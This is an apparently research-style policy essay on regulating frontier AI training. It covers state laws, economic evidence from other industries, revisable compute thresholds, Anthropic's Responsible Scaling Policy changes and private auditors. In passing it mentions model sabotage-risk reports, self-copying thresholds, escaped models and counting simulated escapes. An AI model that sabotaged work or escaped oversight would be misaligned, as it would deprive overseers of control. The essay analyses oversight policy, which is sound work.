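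The figure has little to do with frontier training. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using a list last updated on July 10 of that year, before California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, so passing it would not create the single set of national rules that CCIA has in mind.

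### What happened in other industries

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, a careful study by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and take on other duties. The study followed 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007, all with between 10 and 100 employees when the data began. Larger companies were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

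Companies of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also looked at how companies responded to rising foreign demand for their exports, which normally gives them more reason to innovate. On average, a 10 percent larger market raised patenting by about 1.1 percent. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because growth would have pushed them over the regulatory threshold.

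Aghion and colleagues use a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 percent. Most of the loss comes from companies above the 50-employee threshold, which have less reason to grow because the burden grows with them. This part of the result is more dependent on the model than is the drop at 50 employees.

A frontier law with fixed costs should discourage growth much less. A safety plan costs about the same to write at $600 million in revenue as at $60 billion, so a company already above the law's threshold doesn't pay more as it grows. Under a tax like the French one, a company with $500 million in revenue and a 20 percent profit margin would pay $2.6 million. That is more than twice the highest estimate of the cost of complying with New York's bill, even with the work priced at contractors' rates. A fee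 that rises with revenue is closer to the French case. At the same margin, a fee of 0.5 percent of revenue equals 2.5 percent of profit, although California's proposed fee would count only revenue from that state.

The French rules reduced only incremental innovation. The economists judged how incremental a patent was by how often later patents cited it and how new its text was. Companies that were going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to aim for a major innovation. But an earlier study that compared multinational companies' subsidiaries across countries found that strict employment law reduced radical innovation and left incremental innovation alone, so the French result may not hold for regulation in general.

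The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen when a rule covers everyone. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the regulation caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Few people can tell in advance which app will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. A 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital in Europe and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. It found about 18 percent fewer deals for European technology ventures, relative to American ones, and a drop of about 40 percent in the size of the average deal. Those are short-run effects, and some investors may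 only have been waiting to see how officials would apply the law.

App developers are a poor comparison for frontier developers. Many are individuals with little or no income from their apps, so even a day of legal work may make them quit. No such person trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. The GDPR results are stronger evidence against lowering a compute threshold until it covers universities and start-ups, or against imposing duties on everyone who modifies a model. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) raised a similar concern about open-source projects, whose volunteers often work informally and across borders and have no legal department. But the developer of an open model trained with 10^26 FLOP is almost certainly a large company.

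Medical devices are the best comparison for a licence. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Ariel Dora Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the US Food and Drug Administration waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for approval than companies that followed with similar devices. Stern estimated that a delay this long costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first.

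Technical novelty explained little of the extra wait. Approval became faster once the agency had published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. A frontier AI regulator would begin without such guidelines, and nearly every application would be the first of its kind. A seven-month delay also matters more in AI than in medicine, because a developer may have trained a better model by then. The device study therefore applies to licensing better than the French or GDPR studies apply to reporting duties. It suggests that an agency should publish its tests before it gains the power to delay developers.

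### When rules help an industry

A rule can also increase innovation. CSIS writes that companies must bear the costs of regulation and also recognise their part in building legitimacy and trust. The economic argument comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only an average price, which drives good cars off the market. A hospital that can't judge whether an AI system is safe might buy none, and a credible audit could persuade it to buy. The argument is sound, but CSIS offers no data on how much trust frontier laws have created. The argument also applies better to products on sale than to a rule on training, which customers may never hear about.

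Nuclear power is a better documented case. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on public health. Federal regulators nevertheless did not approve the construction of another new reactor until February 2012. The accident was only one of the causes, since utilities had begun cancelling orders several years earlier, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. But the accident turned many people against nuclear power, and regulators then demanded expensive changes to plants already under construction.

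AI companies face a similar danger. An accident that killed people could lead to much harsher rules than any legislature would pass beforehand, and those rules would also bind companies that had done nothing wrong. Each company pays for all of its own precautions but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, so it has too little reason to be careful. The industry therefore has a reason to want rules, provided that they prevent accidents and don't just produce paperwork.

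Companies may also want rules that give them an advantage over smaller competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. Rules with fixed costs favor large companies. A rule that costs $1 million a year to follow takes 0.2 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales and 0.002 percent from one with $50 billion. People who suspect capture can point out that Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and that OpenAI supports mandatory audits.

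The lobbying so far does not fit a simple story of regulatory capture, in which large companies support rules that hold back smaller rivals. CCIA, whose members include some of the richest AI developers, has fought state laws and asked Connecticut's governor to veto one. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed New York's bill alongside other technology groups, and that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year. The state laws also place their heaviest duties on large developers, which gives start-ups a small advantage until they grow.

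Regulatory capture is a more serious risk under a licensing system. Under California's proposed commission, companies would earn their annual certificates by following "demonstrated best practices" that the commission identifies. Those practices would have to come from companies that already build frontier models. A newcomer with a different and perhaps safer method would have to persuade officials who had seen only the incumbents' methods. The newcomer would also lose more than the incumbents would from each month of review, because it would have no older product to sell in the meantime.

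### The argument from China

Opponents of strict rules often say that slowing American developers would let China take the lead. That depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the delay. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate relies on benchmark scores of models that outsiders could test, so it excludes models that companies in either country had not released.

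Seven months is about 213 days, which gives a rough scale for the delays that particular duties might cause.

| Duty or event | Delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department | None, since training continues | 0% |
| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | 11 days | 5% |
| Federal suspension of Anthropic's top models | Nearly 3 weeks | About 10% |
| First suspension order under the FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days | 21% |
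| First order plus one final order | Up to 135 days | 63% |
| Extra wait for the first device of its kind | 7.2 months | 103% |
| A year-long pause for safety research | 12 months | 171% |

The table overstates some of these losses. A suspension order would stop one company's model, while other American developers would carry on. A delay in release need not delay research, and it keeps a new model's answers away from foreign companies that might use them to train their own. But the table leaves out repeated delays. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every six months, and each review stops all work for one month. The developer falls another month behind schedule with each generation, so it uses up a seven-month lead after seven generations, or about four years. If it can build the next generation while officials review the last one, it never falls more than a month behind.

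The concern that regulation could reduce a country's lead over foreign rivals is a weak argument against reports, audits and short emergency halts, but a strong one against a long pause or a slow licensing process that only one country adopts. It also supports some rules, such as requiring developers to secure their models' weights, because a foreign government that stole them would catch up in a day.

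If the United States and China both stop training for six months, the United States is still seven months ahead when they resume, whereas stopping alone would cut its lead to one month. If both instead obey a cap on training, the United States waits at the cap until China catches up about seven months later. An American government that wants to stay ahead should therefore prefer a pause of equal length to a shared cap, while China has reason to prefer the cap. Either agreement would need inspections of the kind Barnett describes.

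How much a lead is worth also depends on the danger. Someone who fears that a hostile government will use advanced AI for war has good reason to care about every month of a lead. A lead is much less valuable to someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of a model, because an escaped model could do the same damage whichever country trained it.

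## Can a rule be written to change as evidence arrives?

A compute threshold that covers today's frontier models may miss dangerous models in three years, and a precaution that looks essential now may turn out to be useless. Legislators can pass a new law whenever the evidence changes, or they can include a procedure for updating the rule in the original law. Using such a procedure is usually faster than passing a new law, but whoever has the power to update the rule can also use it to weaken the rule.

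### Who can change a rule, and how fast

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under authority granted by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend that to six. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. The Commission has not changed the threshold so far, although the number of models above it has grown from a handful to dozens.

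American drafters have given officials less freedom. The FRONTIER Act would let them raise its threshold but not lower it, and one Senate proposal would require Congress to approve any new definition. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can make the change, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so even if legislators accepted the first recommendations immediately, the new definitions would probably not apply until 2028.

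An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule unless legislators vote to keep it. This forces them to look at the evidence again, but a rule can also lapse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from lawsuits when they shared warnings about hacking, expired on September 30, 2025, during a budget dispute. Congress revived it only in November, for a few months. By contrast, the Commission's power under the EU AI Act to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

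Legislators can also leave the details to outside bodies. The EU AI Act presumes that a company following an official European standard meets the requirements the standard covers, so engineers can update the rules in practice by updating the standard. In May 2023, the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. US federal agencies that adopt a private standard must name a dated edition, so a new edition has no legal force until the agency adopts it.

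The table's last column shows how much the compute needed for a given capability would fall during each process, assuming it falls by a factor of 3 each year.

| Means of revision | Who decides | Time | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 3 to 6 months, plus drafting | 1.3 to 1.7 times, plus drafting |
| California's yearly review | Legislature, on the department's advice | About a year | 3 times |
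| European standards | Private standards bodies, at the Commission's request | More than 2 years | More than 9 times |
| Ordinary US federal rule | Agency | About 4 years | About 80 times |

The four-year figure comes from *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 16 rules that had taken from one to almost 14 years. Agencies can act much faster in some fields. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that addressed a loophole letting Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Congress could similarly let an AI regulator issue temporary rules first and take comments later.

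### What US courts allow

A federal agency that revises a rule may have to defend its authority in court. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, judges who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still draw on the agency's expertise.

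Suppose a federal law covers models "trained with" more than 10^26 FLOP, and developers start distilling smaller models from larger ones. An agency might announce that the compute used to train the larger model counts towards the smaller model's total. Under the old doctrine, the agency's interpretation only had to be reasonable. Now the agency could spend years in court and lose because a judge reads "trained with" more narrowly.

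Congress can avoid much of this problem through careful drafting. The *Loper Bright* majority accepted that a statute may expressly leave a term for an agency to define, or let it regulate within limits set by a word such as "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within those limits and explained its decision. A clause saying that the Commerce Department "shall set the compute threshold by rule, and shall state which computations count" would be much safer than a statute that doesn't say who decides these points. But the drafters have to foresee which terms will need changing. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. An agency could hardly ban frontier training under a general duty to promote safety.

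### If a model can do X, the developer must do Y

A conditional rule needs no later amendment, because its drafters decide in advance what will happen if a stated danger appears. Here is an invented one:

> If a model makes a beginner at least 1.5 times as likely to complete the laboratory steps for producing a virus, its developer must protect the weights against theft and block dangerous answers before training the model further or letting staff use it.

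The drafter has to specify the test, the trigger level and the response. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues is the natural choice for the test. Their pooled analysis estimated the multiplier at about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether those figures trigger the rule depends on its wording.

| Wording of the trigger | Result with these figures | Which trials it rewards |
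|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 1.5 | Not triggered | Neither large nor small |
| The whole plausible range is above 1.5 | Not triggered | Small, vague ones |
| The developer cannot rule out 1.5 | Triggered | Large, precise ones |

The middle wording would give a developer an incentive to recruit few participants, since a small trial has a wide range and almost never triggers the rule. The last wording reverses that incentive, but it could stop harmless models until somebody pays for a large trial. A laboratory trial also takes months, so officials would be tempted to use a computer-based test instead. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on that kind of task, a result that would easily have triggered the rule.

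The level of 1.5 is also a guess. If 10,000 people tried to make a virus and one in 1,000 succeeded, a multiplier of 1.5 would add five successes on average. If only ten people tried, it would add 0.005. Nobody knows how many people would try, or how many of those who completed the steps could then cause an outbreak.

The safeguards that a rule requires in response to new evidence may be inadequate or impossible to implement. Blocking dangerous answers helps only until someone finds a way around the filter. A rule that demanded protection against the best state hackers could become a ban of unknown length, because companies might be unable to comply. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, claims that no company can currently reach the highest of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

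Anthropic has had to revise all three elements of its own conditional rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that in October 2024 the company stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also decided that the level of self-copying and independent operation it had first considered did not call for stronger safeguards after all. In February 2026, it stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, which it had come to find "overly rigid".

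Better tests did not make the decisions any easier. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The policy that took effect two weeks later replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The timing shows why a law should not leave such a decision to the developer, even though it does not prove that Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid crossing it.

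### When rivals do not make the same promise

The February rewrite also removed the best-known part of the policy, which Anthropic had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned stronger ones, such as protecting model weights against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

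Anthropic's promises now depend on what its competitors do. The company gave a collective-action argument for the change. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

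| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
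| The race is close and one rival is careless | No promise to delay |

A "highly capable" model here is one that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. The last situation is the most dangerous and may be the most likely. If Anthropic had four such rivals and each had an 80 percent chance of adopting strong safeguards, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four did so, if they decided independently.

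Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about how much it gave up. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A LessWrong commenter on that post replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise to him as conditional on every other company doing the same. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciates the honesty but thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund also prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They add that the old version discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have led to very costly safeguards or a pause.

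The argument that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe is plausible, but it assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer. Outsiders cannot test that assumption, and Anthropic has an interest in believing it. The argument also supports regulation, as Williams and Freund point out. A statute would bind every developer in the country, so a company that paused under it would not lose ground to domestic rivals, though foreign rivals could still catch up. Under a conditional law, companies would still have the same reason to deny that they had crossed a threshold, so somebody else should run the test or check it.

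### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works for Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars, and pay less attention to how companies achieve them. Government would license private regulators that can show they achieve these outcomes, and companies would have to buy the services of one. Each regulator could write rules, inspect its clients and penalise violations. Because the regulators would compete for clients, they would have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Government would audit the regulators and could set rules to protect their integrity.

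Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market to solve two problems. Legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, but if they leave the details to industry, voters cannot remove the people who decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulatory market would let private experts revise the methods while elected governments kept control of the goals. They accept that it would not work in all circumstances.

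Preventing catastrophe looks like one of the harder goals to assign to private regulators, because government would have too few outcomes to judge them by. Suppose two regulators each oversee five developers for five years. Each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe per year under the first regulator, and a 2 percent chance under the second. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is 78 percent for the first group and 60 percent for the second, so each regulator would probably have a perfect record. Developers could then choose the more lenient regulator, and government would have little evidence against it. Licensing private regulators could work better for goals that officials can measure by counting, such as how many simulated escapes a developer detects.

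In September 2026, California enacted two laws that use parts of this idea. One of them, SB 813, requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These auditors may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must revise its criteria as technology and best practices change. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

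AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit of a company's AI controls for compliance with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove violators and refer them to the attorney general. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on taking such a job during the audit.

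| | Hadfield and Clark | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What government sets | The outcome companies must achieve | Criteria for expert auditors | Registration and conduct rules for auditors |
| Must developers hire a private body? | Yes | No | The digest mentions no such duty |
| Can the private body bind its clients? | Yes | The law gives it no such power | The digest mentions no such power |

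SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire an auditor. An early version, whose digest appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave them a strong incentive to do so. If a private body had certified a model that later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This protects victims from a lax certificate but gives developers less reason to pay for one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. So far the law provides for a supply of auditors, but demand for them may have to come from Illinois, where annual audits become compulsory in 2028.

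A registry of models could let a government respond faster than an audit would. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes requiring developers to register their most advanced models and confidentially disclose what they know about the risks. She and two colleagues originally proposed, in 2023, a threshold for registration just above the largest model then available, and they expected it to move. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a registration could quickly stop sales, though it would not stop the developer from training or using the model.

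### State experiments and federal preemption

The state frontier laws already differ on reporting deadlines and audits. In 1932 Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis praised this kind of variety because one state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country.

States can learn from one another how to write definitions, recruit staff and find competent auditors. They will learn less about which rules prevent accidents, because the same few companies operate in every state. A developer that builds a 72-hour reporting system for New York will probably also use it in California, where the deadline is 15 days, so no state can serve as a comparison group.

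Companies object to the cost of complying with many different rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and warned Connecticut's governor of "a fragmented regulatory environment" before he signed a broad AI law in 2026. Most of these bills don't concern frontier training, and the three frontier laws closely resemble one another. The objection would be stronger if state requirements conflicted, for example if one state required developers to publish details that another required them to keep secret.

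President Trump has sided with the companies. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws and, Broadband Breakfast reports, denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

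Representative Trahan's November 19 outline would replace that ceiling with a floor, so federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. California's 15-day deadline would probably give way to the bill's 72 hours, while Illinois could keep its yearly audits if they were stricter than the federal ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and courts may have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, a state rule requiring developers to publish their safety tests might protect the public by exposing weak tests, or endanger it by showing attackers what to try.

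A federal floor leaves states free to tighten rules when Congress is slow, but it doesn't give companies a single set of duties. It also protects only against federal rules that are too weak, because states couldn't drop a federal precaution that proved useless.

The midterm elections improved the prospects for a floor. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states. But they are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A new federal law therefore still needs Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, though states can act without either.

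### The price of flexibility

A company that orders chips two years ahead wants to know which rules will apply when the chips arrive. If officials could lower a threshold during a training run, the developer might have to stop and write a safety plan for a model it had already half paid for. A law can limit this problem by holding each run to the rules in force on the day it starts. This reduces safety only slightly for a pretraining run that lasts a few months, but a developer could continue reinforcement learning indefinitely, so the protection from newer rules would need an end date.

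Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to influence the rules. Reporters and campaigners follow bills in Congress, but a technical amendment may get attention only from the few developers it affects, who also have most of the relevant data. Reserving seats for safety experts, as SB 813 does in its working groups, helps if those experts have the time and information to challenge the companies' engineers.

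Officials can loosen a flexible rule as easily as they tighten it. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, without having to show that the danger had fallen. An agency's rule is harder to remove. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained the change. A company's own policy is easier to change than either. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions in less than five months.

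Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit relies on a regulator that resets the cap whenever it learns something, and ordinary legal procedures are too slow for that. A statute could come closer if Congress fixed the duties to report incidents and admit inspectors but let an agency revise the compute figure and the approved tests. The agency could tighten those immediately, but the change would lapse after six months unless it completed an ordinary rule. It could loosen them only after publishing its evidence. This design favours caution. Someone who thinks blocking safe models is the worse mistake would want the agency to grant temporary relief quickly and add new restrictions slowly.
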